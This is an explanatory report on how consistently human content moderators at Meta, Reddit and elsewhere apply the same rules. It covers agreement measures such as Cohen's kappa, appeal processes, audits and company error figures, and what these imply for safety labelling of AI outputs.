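# Inconsistent decisions by content moderators applying the same rules, and what they predict for safety labelling of AI outputs

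## What do moderators decide, and what counts as inconsistency?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images, videos and comments may stay on an online platform. Large platforms publish rules, run software that looks for posts that may break them, and pay moderators, also called reviewers, to judge many of the posts that the software cannot settle. Most reviewers work for outside contractors. In January 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said that its partner companies had over 15,000 reviewers, working in more than 50 languages. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, describes a typical reviewer as judging hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each decision, under complex policies that they have to memorise and that often change.

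Moderators applying the same rules do not always reach the same decision, so whether a user's post stays up may depend on who reviews it. This problem is also relevant to safety labelling, which means marking AI outputs as acceptable or harmful under written guidelines so that developers can train, filter or evaluate AI systems. Safety labelling requires many people to apply one long set of rules in the same way, as platforms have required of moderators for years. The two kinds of work are sometimes outsourced to the same companies. Blackwell names Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs as firms that handle both moderation and data labelling.

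### Two layers of rules

The platform's community standards are the public layer of its rules and tell users what they may post. At Facebook, the content policy team writes them. Bickert (2018), who led the team, described it in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* as spread over 11 offices and staffed by subject specialists, including a former rape crisis counsellor and an academic who had spent her career studying hate organisations. The team takes advice from outside experts every week, and the standards change as language and social norms do.

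The company also writes internal guidance, a longer and usually unpublished set of instructions that tells reviewers how to apply the public community standards. Bickert said the aim was to draft rules so prescriptive that the reviewer's decision becomes "as objective as possible". Her post announced that Facebook was publishing its internal guidelines for the first time, and that the public standards now closely mirrored them. But in 2022 the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta created to hear appeals against its decisions, was still citing a separate document for reviewers. The public hate speech rule at the time banned comparing people to animals "culturally perceived as intellectually or physically inferior"; the internal guidance, according to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022), specified that "vermin" counted.

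Meta also told the Board that it instructs reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent, because it wants to avoid subjectivity and keep enforcement consistent. Ignoring intent removes one source of disagreement between reviewers, but also one way for them to notice when the letter of a rule fails to serve its purpose.

Only Meta's specialised teams, not these reviewers, can apply its "escalation-only" policies, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*. These policies include the allowance for newsworthy content and every rule that Meta thinks needs extra context.

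### One post, from report to final decision

In a hypothetical case, a woman finds a leaflet with an ethnic slur on her doormat, photographs it, and posts the picture with the caption "This came through our door today. Shame on whoever printed it." The platform bans the slur but has a policy exception for people who quote a slur to condemn it. A policy exception is a clause that allows otherwise banned content in some uses. The moderation process described below is Meta's, because Meta has published more about its process than most platforms have.

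The post comes up for review when a user reports it or software flags it. Meta checks posts automatically as they go up and removes most violating content before anyone reports it. A post goes to a human reviewer when its sentiment is unclear or its meaning depends on context. Meta ranks the waiting posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, so a leaflet photo with twelve views may wait a long time.

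The post then goes to a reviewer in at-scale review, the high-volume first line. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, Meta tries to choose a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge where context matters. The reviewer works in a standard layout with searchable standards, pop-up definitions, and a tool that highlights slurs. The tool highlights the slur on the leaflet, but the reviewer has to read the caption and judge within seconds whether it condemns the slur. She can leave the post up, remove it, cover it with a warning screen where the policy allows one, or pass it to someone else.

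Suppose a moderator removes a post, and the user who posted it gets a notice and appeals. A second reviewer then looks at the post. If the second reviewer upholds the removal, the post stays down; otherwise a third reviewer breaks the tie, according to Meta's *Appealed content*. This is a best-of-three vote that stops once two people agree. Meta also uses software to review appeals, and it may not get to all of them in busy periods.

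Appeal data are a poor measure of inconsistency, even though an appeal is the only stage of this process where a post routinely gets a second review. Users choose which decisions to contest, for many different reasons, and Meta warns against treating appeal counts as a sign of accuracy. A second reviewer who knows the first decision also provides a weaker test of agreement than one who judges the post without knowing it.

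If the reviewer had left the post up, the person who reported it could have appealed instead. Some platforms offer reporters a weaker option, the "disagreement report". *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes this as a way to flag a decision as wrong with no promise that anyone will look again. Further reports of the same post may not reach a person either. Meta's software automatically rejects new reports once reviewers have cleared a post a certain number of times within a given period.

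Escalation means passing a post from at-scale review to a specialised internal team. At Meta, these teams are subject experts in Global Operations or Content Policy, who can weigh intent and context in ways that first-line reviewers may not. Meta encourages reviewers to escalate when they are in doubt or when content is "trending", though the Oversight Board found that Meta gave them no clear threshold for "trending". After Meta's process ends, a user can appeal to the Board, whose ruling on an individual post binds the company.

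Other platforms have the same basic parts in different proportions. Singhal, Ling and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, compared fourteen platforms and found that all had guidelines, detection and enforcement, with a mix of paid staff, volunteers, user flags and algorithms. Reddit relies on volunteer moderators, who can add local rules for their communities under the site-wide ones.

People now make a shrinking share of these decisions at Meta. In March 2026 the company announced that it would rely less on outside vendors for enforcement as it deployed more advanced AI tools (The Star, *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). Language models have taken over roughly half of human review requests, with more than 90 percent planned for some content types by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn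 AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta claims that the models make 13 percent fewer errors than people, but staff who spoke to the Guardian described systems that miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). The older human decisions still matter because Meta trained the models on them. If reviewers split on posts like the leaflet, the training data contain both answers.

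### Disagreement, error and unanimous error

The figure of "thirteen percent fewer errors" depends on whose standard defines an error. People who complain of inconsistent moderation mean several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Moderation is inconsistent, in the strict sense, when the same rule leads to different decisions on identical content. For example, two neighbours post the same leaflet photo with the same caption on the same afternoon, and one moderator, Ana, removes one copy while another, Ben, leaves the other up. We can tell that these decisions are inconsistent without knowing which one is correct. Ana would also be inconsistent if she removed one copy in the morning and approved another after lunch.

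An enforcement error is a decision that differs from the reference decision, which is the answer the scorer treats as correct, usually that of a policy team or an auditor. For example, Chidi approves a post that offers prescription pills as a "swap", and an auditor later marks it as a banned drug sale. Chidi made an error even though no other reviewer saw the post and could disagree with him. Meta calls this kind of error a false negative, and the wrongful removal of an innocent post a false positive. Facebook told users in 2018 that it audited the accuracy of reviewers' decisions every week. Such audits measure error reliably only if the reference decisions are correct, and people make those decisions too.

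Reviewers can also agree on the wrong answer. For example, five reviewers might all leave up a meme that calls the people of a minority district "weeds" to be pulled up, because their internal guidance lists comparisons to animals and insects but doesn't mention plants. If the policy team meant the rule to cover any dehumanising comparison, all five are wrong, but a manager who tracked only agreement would see a perfect score. Something similar happened at Facebook, where about 40 reviewer decisions cleared a Croatian cartoon that Meta later judged to be hate speech.

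Unanimous error is the hardest of these to catch, and a little arithmetic on the appeals process makes the reason plain. Suppose that any given reviewer would wrongly remove a particular post with probability $e$, independently of the others. After one wrongful removal, the mistake survives an appeal if the second reviewer repeats it, or if the second reviewer spots it and the third repeats it. The chance of that is

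$$e + (1-e)\,e = 2e - e^2.$$

If one reviewer in ten would misjudge the post, an appeal usually fixes the error, which remains only 19% of the time. If nine in ten would misjudge it, the error remains 99% of the time, because extra reviewers rarely correct a misreading that most of them share.

Many differences between moderators' decisions are not inconsistencies. A slur may be an attack in one post and a reclaimed term in another, so a reviewer who removes the first and keeps the second is applying the rule correctly. One Reddit community may ban a post that another allows because their rules differ. A specialised team may reverse a first-line reviewer's decision under an escalation-only policy, using a rule that the reviewer did not have. Meta's cross-check programme gives some posts extra review before removal, and in October 2021 it covered about 550,000 listed users and entities, according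 to Facebook's *Policy Advisory Opinion Request* (2021). A politician's copy of a post could therefore stay up for days while an ordinary user's copy came down at once. The Oversight Board criticised this unequal treatment, but it came from the company's design of the programme rather than from two reviewers applying the same instructions differently.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of posts on which two reviewers give the same answer. It misleads badly when most posts are harmless. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 posts, and each flags 30 as violating, but only 15 posts are flagged by both.

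| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A flags** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **Reviewer A passes** | 15 | 955 | 970 |
| **Total** | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

They agree on 15 + 955 = 970 posts, a raw agreement of 97%, but almost all of these are posts that neither flagged. If each had flagged 30 posts at random, the chance that both flagged a given post would be 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, and the chance that both passed it would be 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409. They would therefore be expected to agree on about 94.2% of posts by chance.

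Cohen's kappa, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.970 - 0.942}{1 - 0.942} \approx 0.48.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two reviewers have a kappa a little under 0.5. A simpler measure leaves out the 955 posts that both passed. At least one reviewer flagged each of the other 45 posts, and both flagged 15 of them.

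If a new reviewer B approves all 1,000 posts without looking, and reviewer A still flags her 30, they agree on 970. Raw agreement is again 97%, but kappa falls to 0.

The same 97% can also describe two reviewers who agree very well. If each flags 500 posts out of 1,000, and 485 of those are the same posts, raw agreement is 97%, chance agreement is only 50%, and kappa is 0.94. So an agreement figure means little unless we know how many posts the reviewers flagged and where the posts came from. Meta's ranking system sends reviewers posts that are likely to violate its rules, and its software decides many of the easy cases first. An agreement figure from that queue is not comparable with one from a random sample of all Facebook posts.

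Kappa measures only whether reviewers agree with each other, so two people who misread a rule in the same way and apply that misreading to every post get a perfect score of 1.

Accuracy is inflated in the same way as raw agreement. If reviewer A's decisions are the reference, reviewer B is 97% accurate, even though she missed half of the violating posts and half of her removals are wrong. High overall accuracy can therefore coexist with heavy disagreement on the posts that matter, which are those that at least one careful reader would remove. Meta told the Oversight Board that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, and the Board calculated that even 99% accuracy would mean a million errors daily.

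## How often do two moderators judging the same post disagree?

In studies where two Reddit moderators from the same team judged the same comment separately, they disagreed on about 13% to 23% of comments. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) knew of only two studies that had tried to measure this disagreement directly when they wrote *Venire*, a paper about a system that sends contested posts to a panel of moderators. Both studies used volunteer moderators rather than paid reviewers.

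### Moderators who re-reviewed old comments

The first study took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Comments there must follow five rules, including bans on rudeness and on accusing others of arguing in bad faith. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) asked 4 of the community's 19 moderators to review old comments and pick the rule, if any, that each one broke. Two moderators labelled each of 134 comments. They saw the comment, the post it appeared under and the comment it replied to. With a few deliberate exceptions, neither had handled the comment before.

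The second study concerned Reddit's science community, whose moderators try to hold discussion to a high scientific standard, according to *Understanding prediction of low-quality comments in online science discourse* (Lucas, 2019). A related paper, *Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse* (Lucas, Alm and Bailey, 2019), combined a survey of moderation habits with a task in which participants labelled forum comments. *Venire*, by Koshy and colleagues, gives the results of both studies and compares the moderators' labels with what had happened to the comments on the live site.

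| | r/ChangeMyView | Science community |
|---|---|---|
| Comments labelled by two moderators | 134 | 222 |
| Comments on which the two disagreed | 13% | 23% |
| Labels compared with the live outcome | 246 | 1,020 |
| Labels that differed from the live outcome | 28% | 26% |

*Venire* lists the two rates in the bottom row in the opposite order, but the sample sizes beside them show which study each belongs to. Its introduction gives the r/ChangeMyView disagreement rate as 16% instead of 13%, without explaining the difference. The higher figure may include cases where two moderators agreed to remove a comment but chose different rules from the list. The gap is only about four of the 134 comments, and the 95% confidence interval for the 13% rate is roughly 8% to 20%.

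For the science community, *Venire* also reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, a measure related to Cohen's kappa that allows different people to judge different comments. This value is close to the kappa of the two imaginary reviewers in the earlier worked example, who agreed on 97% of mostly harmless posts. The science moderators agreed on only 77% of comments, but the figures imply that their labels split about 70 to 30 between the two answers, so chance accounts for less of their agreement.

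The r/ChangeMyView moderators contradicted the live outcome about twice as often as they contradicted each other. If the choice is simply to remove or keep, two moderators disagree with each other exactly when one matches the live outcome and the other does not. Let $d$ be the share of comments on which they disagree, and $b$ the share on which both contradict the live outcome. The share of all labels that contradict the live outcome is then

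$$b + \frac{d}{2}.$$

Setting this to 28%, with $d$ at 13%, makes $b$ about 21%. So on roughly one comment in five, the two moderators agreed with each other and against what had happened on the site. (With $d$ at 16%, the answer is 20%. Both are approximate, because the comparison with live outcomes left out some of the labels.)

The live decisions may still have been right, because a moderator at work may know the user's history or have read the whole argument. The participants also found the survey's layout confusing, which probably produced some mistaken labels. A comment can also stay up because nobody reviewed it, and the sample included 20 comments that no user had reported and no moderator had removed. The 28% therefore mixes disagreement between moderators with the effects of different information and of comments that nobody reviewed. The 13% is a cleaner measure of disagreement,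 since both moderators saw the same material in the same format.

Neither percentage measures disagreement over the community's ordinary comments, because the researchers chose comments with a range of moderation histories. For each rule, they looked for comments that had been reported and removed, removed without a report, reported under the wrong rule, or left up despite a report. Users posted about 441,000 comments during the three months of data collection. A random sample of those would contain many more that nobody would think of removing, so raw disagreement would probably be lower.

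An older study by Lampe and Resnick seems to show better agreement, but it measured whether moderators thought existing decisions were fair, and a person can accept a decision as fair without being sure she would have made it herself. The study examined Slashdot, a technology news site where moderators reviewed one another's decisions. According to Koshy and colleagues, the reviewers called 92% of those decisions fair.

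### Disputes in Reddit's moderation logs

Moderation logs, which record every action moderators take, contain far more decisions than a survey can collect. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of logs from 24 Reddit communities. They kept only approvals and removals, and discarded everything after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in case language models had changed how people moderate. This left 4.27 million actions on about 3.7 million comments, taken by 783 people and 67 bots. The bots, automated accounts that act on fixed instructions such as a list of banned words, took 44% of the actions.

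A comment counted as disputed if at least two moderators had taken different actions on it. In one example from the paper, Reddit's AutoModerator bot removes a comment because of a word in it, a human moderator restores the comment, and a second human moderator removes it again.

Disputed comments account for 578,251 actions, or 13.54% of the total. The paper's abstract describes this as "one-in-seven moderation cases", but the figure is a share of actions, not comments. Each disputed comment has at least two actions, so there are at most about 289,000 disputed comments, less than 8% of the 3.7 million comments.

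In 87% of these disputes, a bot acted first and a person last, and in nearly all of those the person's approval directly followed the bot's removal. In one case, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for banned topics matched the letters "tren". A moderator who restores that comment is correcting the filter, which is not evidence that two people would read the rule differently. A community may also deliberately set its filters to catch too much and rely on people to restore the harmless comments.

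Two other figures in the paper are inconsistent. Alipour and colleagues write that 53.86% of disputed cases involve only human moderators, and that both the first and the last moderator were human in 7.79% of disputed cases. A case with only human moderators must begin and end with a human, so the second percentage should be at least as large as the first.

People probably took 53.86% of the actions in disputed cases, and bots took the other 46.14%. The counts behind these percentages, 311,465 and 266,786, add up to exactly the number of actions in disputed cases. The split is also about what we would expect if the typical dispute is one removal by a bot and one approval by a person. Alipour and colleagues do not give this explanation, so it remains an inference. If it is right, their abstract's figure of almost half for disputed cases involving automated decisions is far too low, because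 a bot acted first or last in 92% of them. Alipour and colleagues kept the figure in the abstract they published in the conference proceedings in May 2026.

### Why logs miss most disagreement

Disputes that began and ended with a human moderator make up 7.79% of at most 289,000 cases. That is at most about 22,500 comments, or 0.6% of the comments in the logs. The re-review studies found disagreement on 13% and 23% of comments, rates more than twenty times as high.

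Much of this gap arises because a log shows a dispute only when a second moderator looks at the comment, disagrees with the first decision, and reverses it. On Reddit a single moderator usually makes the decision because teams don't have time for more, as Koshy and colleagues point out in *Venire*. Suppose Ana removes a comment that Ben would have approved. If Ben never sees it, or sees it and decides it isn't worth an argument with Ana, the log contains one action and the comment counts as undisputed.

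If moderators would disagree on 15% of comments, but a second person reviewed only a random 4% of them, the log would show disputes between human moderators on 0.6% of all comments. We can't use the same calculation to work out the true rate of disagreement from a real log, because a comment is more likely to get a second review when a user complains or a colleague notices something odd.

A comment counts as undisputed here if nobody reversed the decision on it, which is a much weaker standard than two moderators agreeing. In the political communities in the sample, AutoModerator removed comments for words like "idiot" and "insane", including one by a user who said he was scrolling through comments "like an idiot". Human moderators rarely reversed these removals. It's hard to believe they would all have judged such a comment to be an insult if asked.

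Dispute counts taken from logs can also include cases where nobody disagreed. Almost 40% of the comments with a usable reason in the log were included because moderators had put a whole conversation under review. If one moderator removes every comment in a heated thread and another restores them the next day, each comment meets the definition of a dispute because two moderators took opposite actions on it, even if they had agreed on the plan from the start.

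The reasons in the logs give some idea of where disputes occur, although only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments have an interpretable reason. Trolling accounts for almost 10% of disputed cases and about 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (users of one community disrupting another as a group) are also more common among disputed cases. Format rules, such as a minimum comment length, appear mostly in undisputed cases.

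The choice of communities also limits the results. A Reddit community's logs are private unless its moderators invite a bot to publish them, and communities that do this are unusual. Most of the 24 in the sample cover politics or controversial subjects, including r/conspiracy, r/socialism and r/moderatepolitics. Alipour and colleagues also needed at least 250 disputed cases ending in removal and 250 ending in approval from each community, which excluded communities whose moderators seldom reversed one another. Both the subjects and this threshold suggest that disputes are more common in the sample than on Reddit as a whole. But moderators may hesitate to overrule a colleague when they know the public can read their logs.

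### Arabic speakers and Facebook's deleted posts

Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who should set the Standards?*, had many more people judge each post. They asked Arab Facebook users for posts that the platform had deleted and collected 448, most about the conflict between Palestinians and Israelis. Ten other Arab users then judged each post twice, once by Facebook's community standards and once by their own opinion of whether it should be deleted.

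In about 60% of judgments under Facebook's community standards, annotators found that the post broke no rule. When they gave their own opinion, 71% saw no need for moderation. The difference suggests that annotators sometimes thought a post broke Facebook's rules but should stay up anyway.

The 60% measures how often ordinary readers differed from Facebook, not how often they differed from each other. If all ten annotators cleared the same 60% of posts and condemned the rest, the average would be 60% and they would never have disagreed with each other. If six cleared each post and four condemned it, the average would also be 60%, but two annotators picked at random would disagree on more than half of the posts.

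The result is also weak evidence that Facebook's reviewers made mistakes. Users volunteered the posts, and people are more likely to send in a deletion they resent. All the posts had been deleted, so the study could not detect cases in which Facebook was too lenient. The annotators were not trained moderators and worked from the public standards, whereas Facebook's reviewers also had internal guidance. According to Magdy and colleagues, Facebook disclosed in 2024 that it had banned posts containing the Arabic word "shahid", usually translated as "martyr", and had lifted the ban. A reviewer who followed that instruction and an annotator who had never heard of it could reach opposite decisions without either being careless.

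### Users, software and one paid moderator

Only one of these studies, Barnoy's *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (2026), includes the decisions of paid moderators. It uses data from the comment sections of AOL, a US news portal where a company called OpenWeb handles moderation. OpenWeb showed its registered users the bare text of 16 real comments, without the article or the conversation around them, and asked what the site should do with each one. Barnoy analysed the answers for ten of the comments, two from each of five categories of abuse. The 863 participants made 8,588 decisions about these ten, which Barnoy compared with the earlier decisions of OpenWeb's automated system and of a paid moderator.

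If a share $p$ of users would publish a comment, two users picked at random will disagree about it with probability about $2p(1-p)$. The last column of the table gives this probability for each comment. "Doxxing" means publishing someone's private details.

| Comment | Users who would publish | Automated system | Paid moderator | Chance that two users disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doxxing, first | 91% | publish | publish | 17% |
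| Personal attack, first | 83% | publish | publish | 28% |
| Violence, first | 82% | publish | publish | 29% |
| Doxxing, second | 78% | publish | block | 35% |
| Sexually explicit, first | 67% | publish | block | 45% |
| Hate speech, first | 58% | publish | block | 49% |
| Personal attack, second | 56% | hold | block | 49% |
| Violence, second | 51% | hold | block | 50% |
| Hate speech, second | 50% | hold | publish | 50% |
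| Sexually explicit, second | 45% | publish | publish | 50% |

On average, two users would disagree about 40% of the time. That is well above the rates for Reddit moderators who re-reviewed comments, but the comparison doesn't show that training or experience reduces disagreement, because OpenWeb picked the ten comments as typical examples of abuse. It also asked users what they thought should happen, not whether a comment broke AOL's rules, so two users who disagreed may have been applying different standards. Their reasons support this. For 38% of the decisions to publish, users said the comment was not toxic, and for 35% they said it was toxic but not enough to remove.

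Users matched the paid moderator's decision 54% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.09) and the automated system's decision 65% of the time (kappa 0.19). The system and the paid moderator differed on four of the ten comments, including both examples of hate speech. Some of these differences were not straightforward contradictions, because comments the system published then went to a paid moderator for checking, and a later block was part of the normal process.

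Each comment in Barnoy's data got a final decision from only one paid moderator, so the data can't be used to measure how often two would disagree. None of the other studies had two paid reviewers independently judge the same post either. The Reddit figures of 13% and 23% are a poor substitute because the working conditions are so different. Paid reviewers at Meta have longer and more detailed instructions than Reddit volunteers, which should reduce disagreement, but they have only seconds for each post and may know little about the community it came from, which should increase it.

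## What have audits and company error figures found?

Audits and company statistics cover paid reviewers, unlike the studies of volunteers. Most compare a decision with a reference decision, so they measure enforcement error rather than disagreement between reviewers. Since 2018 Facebook, now Meta, has repeatedly put its error rate at around one decision in ten. But its figures cover different kinds of decisions, and the company judged which ones were wrong. Outside investigators have found Facebook making opposite decisions on similar posts, but they can't tell how often it does so.

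### ProPublica's 49 posts

*Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules* (2017) drew on more than 900 posts that readers had sent to ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom that had revealed some of the secret rules for Facebook's reviewers earlier that year. The reporters asked Facebook to explain its decisions on 49 items, all sent in by people who believed that reviewers had made a mistake. Most of these people complained that Facebook had left hate speech up.

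Facebook admitted 22 mistakes and defended 19 decisions. The other eight items don't count for or against its reviewers. Facebook said six of them broke its rules but no reviewer had judged them, because users hadn't flagged them correctly or the author had deleted them. Several of these were private messages whose recipients had blocked the sender without reporting the message. Facebook said it didn't have enough information to respond to the last two.

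Facebook initially made opposite decisions about two posts that attacked Muslims and broke its hate speech rules. It removed a one-line comment that read "Death to the Muslims", but when a reader, Holly West, reported a graphic image with the message that the only good Muslim is a dead one, Facebook told her it was acceptable. It removed the image only after ProPublica asked about it.

Users had reported the comment repeatedly, which may be why it came down. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of removing a post, and one removal was final, the chance of the post coming down after five separate reviews would be $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. Annie Ramsey, a feminist activist, founded a group whose members reported the same posts together. Users who did this hoped that one report would reach a sympathetic moderator. The tactic can work only if reviewers' decisions vary, because reviewers who all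 read the rule the same way would give the same answer to every report. Facebook's cap on repeat reviews of a post limited the tactic.

Some decisions that looked contradictory to users followed from the rules. Facebook kept up a photo of a woman in a shopping cart but removed a similar one with a caption about returning a "defective sandwich-maker". The woman in the second photo was bloodied, and Facebook's guidelines banned images that mocked victims of serious injury. Facebook also told ProPublica that its rules allowed attacks on a religion but not on its members, so one anti-Muslim post could stay up and another come down without any reviewer making a mistake.

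The investigation shows that Facebook's reviewers made contradictory decisions, since one confirmed pair is enough to prove that, but it doesn't show how often they did. Facebook admitted to mistakes in 22 of the 41 decisions it could assess (54%), but readers had picked those posts because they disagreed with the outcome. At the time, Facebook was deleting about 66,000 posts a week that users had reported as hate speech, according to Osofsky in *The Ongoing Battle to Fight Hate*. If only 1% of those deletions were wrong, that would be 660 a week, more than enough to supply ProPublica with examples. The sample also can't show whether Facebook removed too much or too little overall, because people who see a hateful post stay up may be more or less likely to contact a journalist than people who lose a harmless post.

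Osofsky, then Facebook's vice president for global operations, wrote that 28 of the 49 items broke the rules and 19 complied, and that Facebook stood by its decision to keep those 19 up. The 28 is evidently the 22 conceded mistakes plus the six items that nobody had judged. But ProPublica's list of individual decisions shows that at least four of the conceded mistakes were acceptable posts that Facebook had wrongly removed. Five of the 19 decisions that Facebook defended were also removals. Osofsky's count seems to treat every mistake as a failure to remove something, which hides the wrongful removals.

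More recent collections of complaints have the same weakness. Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). Meta may have made more mistakes in 2026, or more people may have learned where to report them.

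### Researchers who reported hate speech themselves

For *Report and repeat*, Carlson and Rousselle (2020) found hate speech on Facebook, reported it themselves, and recorded whether the company removed it. Facebook removed about half of what they reported.

The rate here is a share of the posts that Carlson and Rousselle chose, and they compared Facebook's decisions with their own judgement that a post was hate speech. Facebook's narrow definition allowed many prejudiced posts that didn't explicitly attack a protected group, including some that ProPublica asked about. So when Facebook left up a post that the researchers expected it to remove, the reviewer may have made an error or may have read the rule differently from the researchers.

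In a study of this kind, researchers could measure inconsistency by posting identical copies of the same text and reporting each one separately. Any difference in outcome would be an inconsistency, whatever the correct decision was. The researchers would need to prevent Facebook's software from recognising the copies and applying one decision to all of them. Publishing hate speech to test its removal would also raise an ethical problem.

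### The advisers who checked Facebook's audit

Facebook had been auditing its reviewers' accuracy for some time, and in 2018 it set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group to assess its enforcement statistics. Two Yale professors, Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler, chaired the group. Its members weren't Facebook employees but were paid for their work, which Princeton University's public affairs school described as standard for such boards (Princeton SPIA, 2019). Facebook gave the group confidential details of how it sampled posts, labelled them and measured violations.

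Plumb (2019) reported in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* that the group found Facebook's accuracy audit well designed, "if executed as described". Plumb was Facebook's head of product policy research, so this is the company's own summary of the findings. The finding is about the audit's design and assumes that Facebook followed it. Plumb gave no error rate, and even a well-designed audit can find a high one.

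The group also assessed the three statistics that Facebook was then publishing: prevalence (how likely users are to see violating content), the amount of content that Facebook acted on, and the share of that content that it found before anyone reported it. The group considered them reasonable, but none measures how often reviewers are right. It recommended that Facebook also publish the accuracy of its enforcement and how often people disagree with its decisions.

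Facebook soon began publishing how much content users appealed and how much it restored. Meta didn't publish a global accuracy figure until December 2025, more than six years after the group's report. In the meantime, according to New America's *A Deeper Look at Facebook’s Second Update of their Civil Rights Audit*, the audit highlighted one recurring error, the removal of posts that mocked or criticised hate speech, and noted that Facebook was testing a new review form.

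### Company error figures since 2018

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the company's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. This is the most useful company figure for studying human moderators, because it excludes decisions made by software. Zuckerberg didn't explain who judged the calls wrong, but the figure presumably came from Facebook's internal audits.

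A Forbes headline from June 2020, cited in The Future of Free Speech (2023), put Facebook's moderation mistakes at 300,000 a day, which is a rough estimate rather than a count. That is a tenth of the three million items that users and software flagged daily, according to a report from New York University's Stern School of Business. If the estimate comes from applying a 10% error rate to the three million items, it assumes that a person judged every flagged item and that the error rate was the same for all of them.

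The Oversight Board based its figure of a million errors a day on an accuracy rate of 99%, which it chose as an illustration and did not measure. In the same opinion, on Meta's cross-check programme, the Board criticised the company for not showing that it tracked whether decisions made through cross-check were more accurate than its ordinary ones.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, published a less flattering estimate in January 2025, when he announced looser content rules. He wrote that Meta had removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. This is an error rate among removals, whether made by people or software, and Meta decided what counted as a mistake.

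Meta now reports "precision", the share of removed or otherwise restricted content that did break the rules. It estimates this by having people relabel a sample of that content, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of June 2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

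| Date and speaker | Share wrong | Denominator | Who set the reference decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Zuckerberg | More than 10%, depending on content type | Decisions by review teams | Not stated |
| 2022, Oversight Board | 1%, as a hypothetical | About 100 million enforcement attempts a day | Nobody |
| January 2025, Kaplan | 10% to 20%, as a possibility | Removals in December 2024 | Meta |
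| Third quarter of 2025, Meta | Under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | Removals | Meta's labellers |
| End of June 2026, Meta | About 9% on Facebook, about 8% on Instagram | Content that Meta acted on | Meta's labellers |

Error rates depend heavily on the denominator. Meta's announcement for the third quarter of 2025 described the same mistakes as about one in ten removals and as fewer than one in 1,000 of all items users produced. The second number is small mainly because Meta leaves almost everything up. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* puts mistaken removals that quarter at about 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together these come to about 570,000 a day.

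A platform can make fewer mistakes without its decisions becoming more accurate. In August 2025 Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began trying to remove less. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 10% of the removals are wrong. If it then removes only 25,000, again with 10% wrong, its mistakes fall from 10,000 to 2,500, a 75% reduction with no improvement in judgement. Social Media Today made a similar criticism, that Meta was letting through content its systems could have caught and presenting the result as a success.

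Volume doesn't affect precision in this way, but precision leaves out every violating post that Meta fails to remove. A reviewer who removes only the most blatant threats could have a precision of 100%.

A global average can also hide poor results on difficult rules. In a quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of spam items on Facebook and fewer than 10 million items that break its rules on violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). If it were right about 92% of 300 million spam removals and 60% of 8 million removals for violence, its precision across the two would still be 91%. Most disputes about context and intent concern rules like the one on violence, so readers can learn little about those cases from the overall figure.

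Precision also does not separate human error from software error. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistaken removals in the last quarter of 2025.

### Mistakes in the reference decisions

Meta's labellers make mistakes too. Suppose that every removal in a sample was correct, and that one labeller, who is right 90% of the time, checks each of them. She will mark 10% of the removals as wrong, and measured precision will be 90% although the platform made no mistakes at all. Meta says that it may have two people label an item, with a third to settle any disagreement. If all three are independently right 90% of the time, their combined answer is right 97% of the time, because

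$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972.$$

So some of the removals that Meta counts as mistakes may have been correct, with the error made by the labeller. Meta acknowledges that labelling errors happen but says they typically don't affect the measurement. It hasn't published how often its labellers disagree, which would help outsiders judge that claim.

A change in how reviewers label content can also look like a change in what is on the platform. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the increase to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how people labelled the samples. If that explanation is right, the statistic rose by about half without a matching change in what users saw. Meta also said that later reports would include prevalence measured with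 AI tools, which could shift the figures again.

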